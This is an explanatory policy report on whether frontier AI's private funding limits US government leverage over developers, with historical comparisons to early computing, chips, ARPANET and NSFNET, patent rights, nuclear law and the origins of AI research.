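# The US government and frontier AI companies, and whether AI's private origins limit state leverage

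## What does it mean to say that AI did not come from the government?

A few private companies build the most capable AI systems in the United States, and they pay for the work mostly with investors' money and their own revenue. By contrast, the federal government paid for the early work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet, and directed much of it. Former officials and policy researchers have used this contrast to explain why the government seems to have less control over AI than it had over earlier technologies of similar strategic importance. The contrast is partly true, but how far it is true is a separate question from whether it reduces the government's power.

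### The companies and the agencies

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. The main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, the owner of Facebook; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Nvidia, which designs the chips that most of the industry uses, and Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and has models of its own, also come up often in these developers' dealings with Washington. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

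No single federal agency is in charge of these companies. The White House issues executive orders and has an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which held its first official meeting in October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it; Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is responsible for building a system for companies to report breaches and hacks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By early December the task force had agreed dates with the six companies for hiring outside auditors and setting internal controls, but the pledges remained voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

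The Defense Department buys AI for the armed forces. The administration now calls it the Department of War, a "secondary designation" under an executive order of 5 September 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified government systems.

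The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models with developers and was founded by the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories and leads the "Genesis Mission", a presidential order directing it and the science agencies to adopt AI. Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* that representatives of 24 technology companies attended the first official meeting on that order, in December 2025. Congress writes the statutes and approves funding. Trump unveiled a legislative framework for AI in March 2026, but it is not binding until Congress turns it into law.

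### Who makes the claim

On 24 October 2024 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave a speech at the National Defense University to launch a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. He said AI differed from electrification, nuclear weapons, spaceflight and the internet in three ways: it was moving unusually fast, experts disagreed widely about where it was heading, and "private companies are leading the development of AI, not the government". Sullivan said that many of the technological leaps of the previous 80 years had come out of public research, public funding or government purchasing, and that the government had used its early role to shape them.

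He acknowledged that the Defense Department and other agencies had funded a large share of AI work in the 20th century, but said the private sector had propelled much of the last decade's progress. He also saw a benefit in this, since taxpayers did not have to pay the full cost of training.

According to the memorandum, the recent shift in the field occurred "mostly outside of Government". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an annotated edition of the text, *Noteworthy* (2024), in which Vivek Chilukuri compared frontier AI with the Manhattan Project and the defence industry. A few government laboratories drove the research in the Manhattan Project. In the defence industry, a few large firms do the work, but the government is their ultimate client. Frontier developers fit neither pattern because they govern themselves and sell mostly to other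 private companies and to foreign governments.

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, has put the claim more strongly. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he said that of revolutionary technologies, AI was "probably the first one since the railroad" to come almost exclusively from the private sector. Private firms may have done the work on nuclear weapons and space, he said, but the government was "cutting the check". Who paid is a sensible test, since people don't call the atomic bomb a private invention even though DuPont, General Electric and Chrysler all worked on the Manhattan Project.

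Even the railroad, the model case of a privately built technology, had a good deal of government involvement. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes how private companies did most of the planning and construction while the government arranged the laws and permits and set safety rules for track gauges, air brakes and couplings. The article also offers a more careful version of the claim that AI did not come from the government. According to the article, AI has roots in government-funded science and still benefits from publicly supported research, but scaling it up, which means training larger models with more chips and more data, "has been essentially a private-sector activity".

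Eunji Emily Kim, a fellow at the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* (2026) that a government absent from the foundations of a technology loses influence over how companies build it and loses sight of where it is going. Kim attributes much of this loss to timing. When the internet was young, the state moved first and investors waited to see whether it would be profitable. AI's commercial promise was visible early, and a small number of firms already had the data and programmers, and eventually had the computing power too. They built the foundations of AI before anyone was considering how to govern it.

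Sullivan, Buchanan and Collins all served in the Biden White House, and Buchanan now advises AI companies, including Anthropic, as the article discloses. Buchanan and Collins want a bargain between the industry and the state, which gives them some reason to stress how much each side lacks. But writers with other purposes make the same claim. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines what would happen if the government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. It also treats the lack of state involvement so far as a departure from nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications.

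### Ideas, money and ownership

Someone who says that AI did not come from the government may mean that private researchers had the ideas, that private investors paid to turn them into large working systems, or that private companies own and understand those systems today. Any one of these could be true without the others.

The proponents concede that the government contributed many of the ideas behind AI, as Sullivan did when he credited the Defense Department with so much of the 20th-century work. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of essays by the heads of AI companies, goes further. It cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that public investment produced much of the internet, GPS, touchscreens and the basic research behind deep learning (the training method on which current models rest), and that private firms then captured almost all of the commercial use. But having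 funded research forty years ago does not much help the government adopt new models now. Buchanan described officials in the defence and intelligence agencies who answer talk of new AI by recalling that "we funded a lot of AI research in the 1980s". He replied that the agencies should worry about how quickly they can get the newest commercial model into their classified work.

The claim is strongest on funding. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and Anthropic alone raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. The Defense Department's 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites as a sign of the government's interest, were capped at $200 million each. Even if all four companies had received the full amount, the total would have been less than 0.3%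 of that year's private investment. The department was also buying capabilities for military use, not financing the companies' growth.

Buchanan and Collins have a plausible explanation for the imbalance. Nuclear weapons and spaceflight had no immediate commercial use, so the state had to pay. AI firms found paying customers quickly and could build on cloud computing, which private companies already ran well. Capital markets now fund AI on a scale that would once have required a government. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes that most of the talent also works in industry, though it may have attracted the money rather than followed it.

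Ownership is about as lopsided. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models released in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which Kim cites. Developers also normally hold the weights of their best models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the model's architecture they make up a working system.

Buchanan and Collins complain that the government knows worryingly little about a technology it is not inventing. But Kim points out that the firms do not fully understand what their systems can do either; they train larger models, watch what emerges and adjust. This weakens part of Kim's own argument. If nobody can see where the technology is heading, public funding would not have given the government a clear view of it. Funding would probably still have given the government the right to see what emerged at the same time as the developer, which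 has some value.

Private ownership could also end. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy how likely it was that a government-led project would build and acquire the first AI at a certain very advanced level, assuming that the United States gets there first and by 2035. The average estimate was 34%, with an uncertainty range of 11% to 61%. The panel was small, but its estimate suggests that continued private development is far from certain.

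People draw opposite conclusions from private companies' lead in AI. According to *The Compulsory Imaginary*, company chiefs present AGI as a private achievement so important that it entitles private firms to authority over its governance. Sullivan and Kim conclude from the same lead that the government should do more. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that origins matter little, because governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every dual-use technology (one with civilian and military applications) that changed the balance of state power, whoever created it. A single counterexample would disprove that claim about every such technology, but the paper is right that a government can have power over a company without having paid for its product.

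### Where leverage comes from

Leverage is the government's ability to get a developer to do something it would not otherwise do, or to stop it from doing something it otherwise would. A company that tests its models for dangerous abilities because it wants to is not responding to leverage, even if an official also asked for the tests. The government can draw leverage from its purchases, its legal powers, its control over things developers need, its knowledge, and the rights that come with funding.

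The government has leverage as a customer because it can leave, but it can punish a company for refusing its demands and still not get what it asked for. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI struck a deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's contracts (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's demands. The government also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which can shut a supplier out of contracts and subcontracts. *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) called this step highly unusual. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the treatment of Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent", even though his own company had won a contract that day (Semafor, 2026, *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift*).

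The government can impose legal requirements on companies whether or not they want its contracts. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023, required companies that trained large models to share their safety test results with the government. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* calls the order the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI development. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The companies had stayed in the private sector throughout, and the rules changed because a new president had a different policy.

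Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on AI and security (Federal Register, 2026) commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector". The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's policy brief on the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concludes that federal leverage under it rests on "incentives and partnership rather than compulsion". The government chose this approach for one order and has not given up compulsion elsewhere. For example, the Commerce Department has extended export controls to advanced AI models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* records.

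Developers also need some things that only the government can grant, such as visas for foreign researchers. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on applications for the H-1B, the visa that highly skilled immigrants most commonly receive. The fee applied to employers in general, so it was not an attempt to steer AI companies in particular. Officials gain leverage over a company when they make access to something it needs depend on how it behaves.

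Officials need to know about a capability before they can object to it. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate new models before their public release, looking for risks in cybersecurity, misuse and national security more broadly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Officials who see a model early can ask for changes or warn the White House. But they depend on the companies' agreement for that early access, so this leverage is rather fragile.

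When private investors pay for research, the government most clearly lacks a funder's rights to choose the aims of the research and attach conditions to the money. Kim's example is ARPANET, the Defense Department network that carried its first message in 1969 and later grew into the internet. DARPA, the department's research agency, set the research agenda. Federal agencies defined the protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data, and private firms worked within a framework the state had designed. No federal agency played that role when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scaled up their models.

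## How did public money give the government control over computing and the internet?

Federal agencies could steer early computing because they paid for most of it, and the early internet because they ran the network. Neither kind of control lasted. Commercial demand for chips outgrew government purchases during the 1960s, and between 1995 and 2016 officials chose to hand over the parts of the internet they still supervised. Public funding also creates some legal rights that last longer, but they are narrower than one might expect and hardly apply to a model that a company trained with its own money.

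### Computers and chips

The Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic digital computer, which began running at the University of Pennsylvania in late 1945. From then until about 1960, the government supplied roughly three-quarters of the money in computing, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for the field. IBM received more than half of its research and development money from federal contracts in the 1950s, and about 35% as late as 1963.

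The National Research Council describes federal money as one part of a system that also included universities and companies. *Funding the future* (Haddad, 2026) quotes the Harvard historian Matthew Hersch making a stronger claim, that without American government support "the digital electronic computer would not exist". This is less defensible, because nobody can test it and telephone and business-machine companies would probably have wanted such machines eventually.

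An agency that commissioned a computer could decide what kind of machine it would be. When the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore ordered a supercomputer in 1955, the terms of the competition required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. An agency could also withdraw funding. The Office of Naval Research, which was funding the Whirlwind computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to cut the project's annual budget in 1951 from $1.15 million to $250,000 after its estimated cost had more than tripled. Whirlwind survived because the Air Force wanted it for air defence. But agencies had these powers only over the projects they funded. None had a general plan for the industry or could tell IBM what to sell to a bank.

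In chips the government started from a weaker position, since companies made the main inventions with their own money. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947. It feared that the military would classify the device and restrict it to military use, so it told the military only a week before the public announcement. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND Corporation paper on the chip industry, points out that Bell could wait this long only because it had paid for the research itself. Private funding made a difference only for a short time. The government soon moved to give Bell a contract to speed up transistor development, and in the 1950s the Defense Department supported about a quarter of the laboratory's transistor research.

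In 1958, again without government funding, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first working integrated circuit, a device that combines several components on one piece of semiconductor. Private customers were sceptical, and IBM, the largest of them, decided against using integrated circuits in its new line of computers. But NASA chose them in 1962 for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force soon did the same for the Minuteman II missile. The government was briefly almost the whole market, according to figures collected by Slomovic.

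| Year | Federal share of US integrated circuit shipments | Shipments to the federal government ($ million) | All shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 312 |

The federal figures for 1962 to 1964 are estimates. The government lost its dominance because other buyers entered the market, even though it bought nearly 30 times as much in 1968 as in 1962. Its share of all semiconductors, including single transistors, fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977.

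While the government dominated the chip market, suppliers built what it asked for. Military demand for parts that worked across a wide range of temperatures helped move the industry from germanium to silicon. The armed forces also insisted on a second supplier for each part, which spread know-how between firms. As the civilian market grew, commercial chip makers became less willing to meet military requirements, such as unusual reliability tests and a supply of the same chip for the whole life of a weapon system.

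In 1979 the Defense Department tried to recover its position by funding the development of very fast military chips. The programme had cost nearly $1 billion by 1988. Its contracts restricted the publication and sharing of technical data, and participants also faced export licensing and possible classification of their work. Intel refused to take part, and both Intel and Advanced Micro Devices cited possible security restrictions as a reason. Intel meanwhile paid for its own chip with more than a million transistors. IBM took part but combined the programme's technology with its own proprietary technology, which the department could not force it to share.

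A funder can impose strict conditions only on companies that want the money. Frontier AI developers can raise far more from private investors than the Pentagon has offered them, so their position is closer to Intel's than to that of the chip makers of 1962.

### ARPANET and the change of protocols

ARPA, as DARPA was then called, had more direct control over ARPANET because it owned the network. In December 1968 it gave the contract for the equipment to Bolt, Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts firm, after IBM chose not to bid. The first node went to the University of California at Los Angeles in September 1969. Only ARPA's contractors could use the network.

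ARPA dictated less of the design than Kim implies by writing that federal agencies defined the protocols. A group of researchers led by Stephen Crocker wrote ARPANET's first common protocol, and university and company teams used ARPA's money to turn its successor into a working system. Kim is partly right, though, because Robert Kahn, who designed that successor with Vinton Cerf, was an ARPA official by then. ARPA also didn't choose what people did with the network. It had built ARPANET to share expensive computers, but the most popular use turned out to be email.

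In 1973, Kahn and Cerf began working on a way to connect ARPANET to radio and satellite networks. Their work led to TCP/IP, the protocols that still carry internet traffic. The Defense Department adopted them as the standard for all its networks of this kind, and *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) set out how every computer on ARPANET would switch to them by 1 January 1983. Each organisation had to convert its own machines and start within about two months. In the meantime, relay machines running both the old and new protocols would pass mail and files between computers that had switched and those that had not. Any computer that missed the deadline would lose access to ARPANET (Internet Society, 2016).

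Officials probably never had more control over the internet's design than when they could set a deadline for about 250 computers, by Postel's projection, and disconnect those that missed it, without a new law or anyone else's consent. They had no such power over IBM, Digital Equipment Corporation and the other companies selling networks that did not use ARPA's protocols. By the late 1980s, IBM's networking business had revenues of several billion dollars a year. The government did a great deal to help the internet succeed, but it could not have ordered that success. The National Research Council attributes it to the internet's open design and to the large base of users that public networks had built up.

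### The ban on commercial traffic

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, built a larger network, NSFNET, in the 1980s. Its high-speed backbone linked five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research centre, and regional networks connected to the backbone. NSF chose TCP/IP for the network and decided what traffic the backbone would carry. Partan (1992), in *access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*, copied that year's policy to a mailing list. The policy allowed open research and education and barred most for-profit activity, including paid consulting and ticket sales for sports events. Suppliers could announce new products for researchers but could not advertise.

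The rules for using the backbone allowed the legal database Lexis to serve law students but not Apple's legal department, according to *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (Kesan and Shah, 2001), a legal history of the internet's privatisation.

NSF's rules covered only its own backbone. Companies with business traffic to send paid commercial carriers, which built their own backbones and connected several of them at the Commercial Internet Exchange. NSF had recognised that the ban on business traffic would encourage private networks, and the industry that the ban helped create eventually made it irrelevant.

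### How the government let go

*Privatizing the Internet* (2010) describes the conflicting demands on NSF. Scientists wanted to keep the network for academic work, Al Gore and other politicians hoped for a larger national network for research and education, and companies wanted to sell access. In 1990 the organisations that ran the backbone for NSF, among them IBM and the telephone company MCI, set up a non-profit corporation that also sold commercial access over the same equipment. Rivals complained of unfair competition, and Congress held hearings. A 1992 law then opened the network to commercial traffic that made it more useful for research and education. NSF redesigned the system so that competing commercial backbones would meet at four exchange points, and retired its own backbone on 30 April 1995.

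NSF was choosing the operators of the exchange points and designing the new system, so it could probably have attached conditions, but it did not require carriers to exchange traffic with one another on fair terms. By 2001 a few firms controlled about 80% of the backbone market. They exchanged traffic with each other for free and decided whether, and on what terms, smaller networks could exchange traffic with them. Kesan and Shah support privatisation but consider this outcome predictable and avoidable. Mueller (2016), in *How Privatization and Competition Freed the Web*, is more enthusiastic and argues that NSF made the modern web possible by giving up control. All three agree that the government gave this power away. Both political parties wanted private companies to own and run the internet, and a senator's proposal to reserve some capacity for non-commercial use failed.

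The Commerce Department kept the power to approve or reject each change to the internet's root zone for another 21 years. The root zone is the master list of endings such as .com and .uk. It sits at the top of the domain name system, which translates names into the numeric addresses that computers use. ICANN, a non-profit corporation founded in California in 1998, managed the list under a contract with the department. On paper, officials could have kept a new ending off the internet or refused to recognise a new operator for another country's ending.

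In practice they mostly approved what ICANN sent them. The best-known attempt to influence a decision was a 2005 letter in which the department asked ICANN to take more time over a proposed .xxx domain ending for pornography. ICANN later rejected the proposal, and approved it only in 2011.

Other governments had long disliked the arrangement. In 2014 the Obama administration said it would give up its role, provided that no other government or group of governments took its place. Four states sued to prevent this, but a federal court in Galveston, Texas, denied their request. Strickling (2016), the official in charge, announced in *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* that the contract had expired on 1 October 2016. He had told Congress that this would complete a "long-promised privatization". Ermert (2016) wrote in *Last Formal Tie To Historic US Internet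 Control Is Cut* that it ended an era of direct American oversight of changes to the root zone. According to NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that had supervised the system, the Virginia company Verisign now maintains the root zone file under a contract with ICANN.

### The rights that come with funding

The government also keeps some legal rights in the research it pays for. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, other non-profits and small businesses own the inventions they make with federal money, and President Reagan extended the policy to large companies in 1983. In return, the government gets a free, permanent licence to use the inventions or have contractors use them on its behalf.

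The licence does not let officials control what the owner does with other customers. NSF helped fund the work behind PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, and Stanford University's patent on it includes a notice that the government has certain rights in the invention. Those rights never let NSF decide how Google ranked pages.

March-in rights go further, because they let an agency require the owner to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms. The agency needs one of four grounds:

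- The owner is not doing enough to bring the invention into practical use.
- The owner is not reasonably meeting a health or safety need.
- The owner is not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
- The holder of an exclusive licence has broken, or never made, a required commitment to manufacture in the United States.

By the end of 2025 no agency had ever used these rights to force a licence. The National Institutes of Health had refused a series of petitions, most of them about drug prices, including one in 2023 over the prostate cancer drug Xtandi. The rights can still serve as a threat. In August 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Harvard University that his department was starting the march-in process over its federally funded patents, during a much wider dispute between the administration and the university. Harvard was open to this threat because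 it had taken federal money on these terms, and it depended on getting more.

Defence contracts have separate rules for software and technical data. For software, the government's rights depend mainly on who paid for development:

- If the government paid for all of it, the government gets "unlimited rights" and may use, change or release the software for any purpose.
- If both sides paid, the government may use it for government purposes, which includes giving it to a competing contractor for government work. After a period, normally five years, its rights become unlimited.
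- If the company paid for all of it, the government gets "restricted rights" to run the software, with tight limits on copying and sharing.
- If the software is a commercial product, the government normally takes the licence that other customers get, unless the terms conflict with federal law or do not meet its needs.

The rule for commercial products normally covers a frontier model trained with private money. The Defense Department gets the rights in the developer's licence and any others it can negotiate, which is one reason a developer's usage policy can matter so much in a military contract.

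Bayh-Dole does not cover such a model either, because it applies only to inventions conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement. A developer may well use a method that was developed under a university grant, and the government would then have a licence to that method but no claim on the model. Even a licence to everything patentable in a model would be of limited use, because it would give the government permission to use those inventions but not a copy of the weights, which developers usually keep secret.

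An agency that pays a developer to adapt a model, say by training it further on classified data, can bargain for stronger rights in the new work. It may not be able to rely on standard clauses for those rights. OpenAI's 2025 defence award, for example, was an "other transaction", a flexible type of agreement that Bayh-Dole and the usual data rules don't automatically cover.

Under a law that dates from 1910, the government can use any patented invention without permission, and the owner can only sue for compensation. The lack of public funding for an invention therefore mainly means that the government may have to pay to use it. No equivalent law entitles the government to a company's secret files.

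### Why nuclear technology was different

Congress controlled nuclear technology through legislation rather than through the government's rights as a funder. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly every plant that could produce it. The act also restricted information about nuclear weapons and about making and using fissile material as soon as that information existed, without any official having to classify it. The government has interpreted this rule to cover people who never received public money.

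The Act explicitly covered privately funded research. If someone lawfully produced fissile material in such research, the commission would take the material and pay them fair compensation. So the government's legal claim did not depend on the Manhattan Project having been publicly funded.

Nationalizing AI would surely be harder politically than nationalizing nuclear technology was in 1946. The government already had the nuclear factories, stockpile and secrets, and no company had a nuclear business to lose, so Congress could put the whole field under state ownership without taking much from anyone. A similar law for AI would take the most valuable assets of some of the country's largest companies, and the government would have to pay for them.

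Congress later let companies own reactors (from 1954) and fissile material (from 1964), but it required them to have licences, so the government kept control after it gave up ownership. Nobody set up a comparable system when NSF withdrew from the internet. The government found information harder to control. In 1979 it won an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after another publication printed similar material. An AI model is like the article in that anyone who obtains its weights can copy them, whereas fissile material is scarce and difficult to make.

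### Did public origins keep the internet governable?

Kim argues that commercialisation in the 1990s changed the internet only superficially, because its protocols and basic architecture remained rooted in public design. In Kim's view, the state therefore kept its control over how the technology worked and could still use regulation, standard-setting and government purchasing.

The government kept a few controls after commercialisation, mainly the root zone contract. The Commerce Department also still limits the wholesale price of .com names through an agreement with Verisign that descends from a 1993 NSF agreement.

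But the government has no special power over TCP/IP, even though it was publicly designed, because the protocol is open and anyone can use it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body, maintains the standards but cannot make anyone adopt them, and the government stopped funding it during privatisation. Kesan and Shah concluded in 2001 that the large backbone companies would decide whether the next version of the internet protocol spread. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies, largely left the backbone companies alone.

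The government's later powers over internet companies came mostly from ordinary law. In 1998, regulators led by the Justice Department made MCI sell its internet business before merging with WorldCom because, according to Kesan and Shah, the merged company would otherwise have owned about 70% of the internet. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a Federal Trade Commission privacy case. In 2024, a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Federal agents can seize a .com domain name with a court order because Verisign, which runs the .com registry, is in Virginia.

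TikTok is a useful test because its owner was a Chinese company that no American agency had funded. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring the owner to sell the app or have it removed from American app stores, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

In Kim's favour, public funding is probably part of the reason so much of the internet industry grew up in the United States, where American courts can reach it. But the same courts can reach the main American AI developers, and private funding does not exempt them. Kim's own proposal for AI also relies on a government being able to govern what it did not build. It is modelled on the rules for genetically modified crops, under which governments in the 1990s decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show that they were safe, without owning the technology or running rival research programmes.

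Kim's argument is stronger on knowledge and speed. The officials who ran ARPANET and NSFNET could find out how those networks worked without anyone's permission, and they could change the protocols on a date they chose. To learn as much about a frontier model, officials today need either a law or the developer's agreement.

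## How much did government research contribute to modern AI?

The US government funded most of the country's academic AI research from the early 1960s to the 1990s, and helped fund several of the methods used in current models. Companies funded the last and by far the most expensive stage, building very large systems with those methods. But the US government deserves less credit for the public contribution than this suggests, because its biggest programmes mostly backed approaches that current models do not use, and some of the most important public funding came from Canada.

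### Private beginnings, public growth

The National Research Council concluded in its 1999 history that the concept of AI "originated in the private sector" but that the field's growth depended largely on public money.

The private contribution began with Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, who published two papers in 1950 on how a machine could play chess. In 1955 he joined John McCarthy of Dartmouth College, Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM in asking the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop on machine intelligence. The foundation had doubts but gave $7,500, mainly for the academics' salaries and expenses, and the companies paid their own researchers. The proposal gave the field its name, and the workshop met at Dartmouth in 1956.

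The military was already funding work presented at the Dartmouth workshop. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon reported there on the Logic Theorist, a program that proved mathematical theorems and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. The Air Force paid for almost all of the project through the RAND Corporation, a think tank it had set up after World War II, and for the computer. In 1957 McCarthy and Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) after the head of a military-funded laboratory there promised them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine.

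IBM lost interest in AI. An internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for the field, though some work on chess and checkers continued. IBM's retreat is probably the best evidence for the National Research Council's conclusion, because the company had been one of the field's main private backers and pulled back within about five years of the workshop, while public agencies kept funding the field for decades without a product to sell.

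### DARPA's money and its conditions

DARPA opened an office for information processing in 1962, and AI grew from a few small projects into a large field. The agency provided most of the country's AI research funding from then until the 1990s. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first director, funded work at MIT and Stanford on theorem proving, language understanding, robotics and chess, according to Defense Media Network's *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*. About a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of MIT's Project MAC went to AI, and the money came with few specific objectives. The third main centre was Carnegie Mellon, where Newell worked. He later said that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

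Researchers could largely choose their own problems for the first 10 to 15 years. DARPA then began to use its position as funder more actively. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own budget line, and researchers had to produce more interim reports and more tangible results. In the same year, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of direct use to the military. After a sceptical British report on AI in 1973, and an American review that raised similar questions, DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) because it had committed heavily to the field.

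In speech recognition, ideas and people moved between public and private employers. In 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. One system may have exceeded its targets, but nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, and DARPA ended the programme without paying for the planned second phase.

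James and Janet Baker worked on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon. Most of their colleagues were giving their systems information about the speaker and the context, but the Bakers used statistics, such as the probability that one word would follow another. They took this approach to IBM in 1975 and later founded Dragon Systems, which survived partly on government contracts and released a successful dictation program in 1997. Today's language models also learn the probability of the next word, though from far longer passages and with a very different kind of program. Claude Shannon had tried a simple version of the idea at Bell Laboratories in the 1940s, so neither the government nor the private sector can claim full credit for it.

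DARPA returned to speech recognition research in 1984 and this time organised annual evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards, using the same test material for every participant. AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory took part alongside DARPA's contractors, and the best techniques quickly spread among them. Such public contests later became important in image recognition too.

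### Strategic Computing and the cuts

In 1983 DARPA announced Strategic Computing, a plan to spend $1 billion over ten years on machine intelligence and faster computers. DARPA promised a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

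The programme also attracted private investors, many of whom backed companies selling expert systems. These programs applied rules supplied by human specialists. They worked well on narrow problems but were hard to update and gave strange answers to unusual questions. New firms made expensive computers designed for LISP, the programming language AI researchers favoured, but cheaper general-purpose workstations soon destroyed that market. The contractors also struggled to meet their military milestones.

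By about 1990 the programme had merged into a wider federal effort on supercomputers and networks. DARPA's budget for basic research in information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

John Alic reviewed Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history of the programme in 2003 (*Computer technology*, Issues in Science and Technology). He noted that managers tried at least eight times to impose a management scheme. Thinking Machines, which built the programme's best-known computers, sold 90% of them to federal agencies or defence contractors before it went bankrupt. Even so, Alic thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, since it had many aims and its results might take decades to appear.

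Alic was right to allow for a delay between research and its results. DARPA's vehicle research supported ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1980s. A later DARPA project at SRI, begun in 2003, led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Many of the engineers who later built self-driving cars trained in the agency's desert races for driverless vehicles. In 2018 DARPA announced a further $2 billion for AI. However, none of these projects was the main source of systems like ChatGPT or Claude, which came from research on neural networks. For much of this period, that research was a minor part of what DARPA funded.

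### From the perceptron to backpropagation

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. The US Navy's Office of Naval Research funded one of the first that could learn, the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo and showed to the press in 1958. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and gave one of two answers depending on whether the total passed a threshold. When the answer was wrong, the program adjusted the weights. Current models also learn by adjusting weights, so their link to the perceptron is direct, though more than fifty years of other work came in between.

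Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights can only learn fairly simple distinctions. Networks with more layers can learn much more, but training them requires working out how much each weight, including those deep inside the network, contributed to a mistake. Backpropagation does this by working backwards through the layers from the error in the output. It then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

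Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Seppo Linnainmaa published the underlying mathematics at the University of Helsinki in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in his work at Harvard in the 1970s. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the version that made it popular. They thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a private charity whose wealth came from the sale of a company that had grown out of RAND's work for the Air Force. The link to public funding is strong, since federal money supported the research itself and had also created much of the private money behind it.

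Government money also supported reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed much of its modern form at the University of Massachusetts starting in the late 1970s, first with Air Force funding and later with NSF support. Developers now use it heavily to train models to reason and to carry out long tasks.

### Canada, ImageNet and the graphics chip

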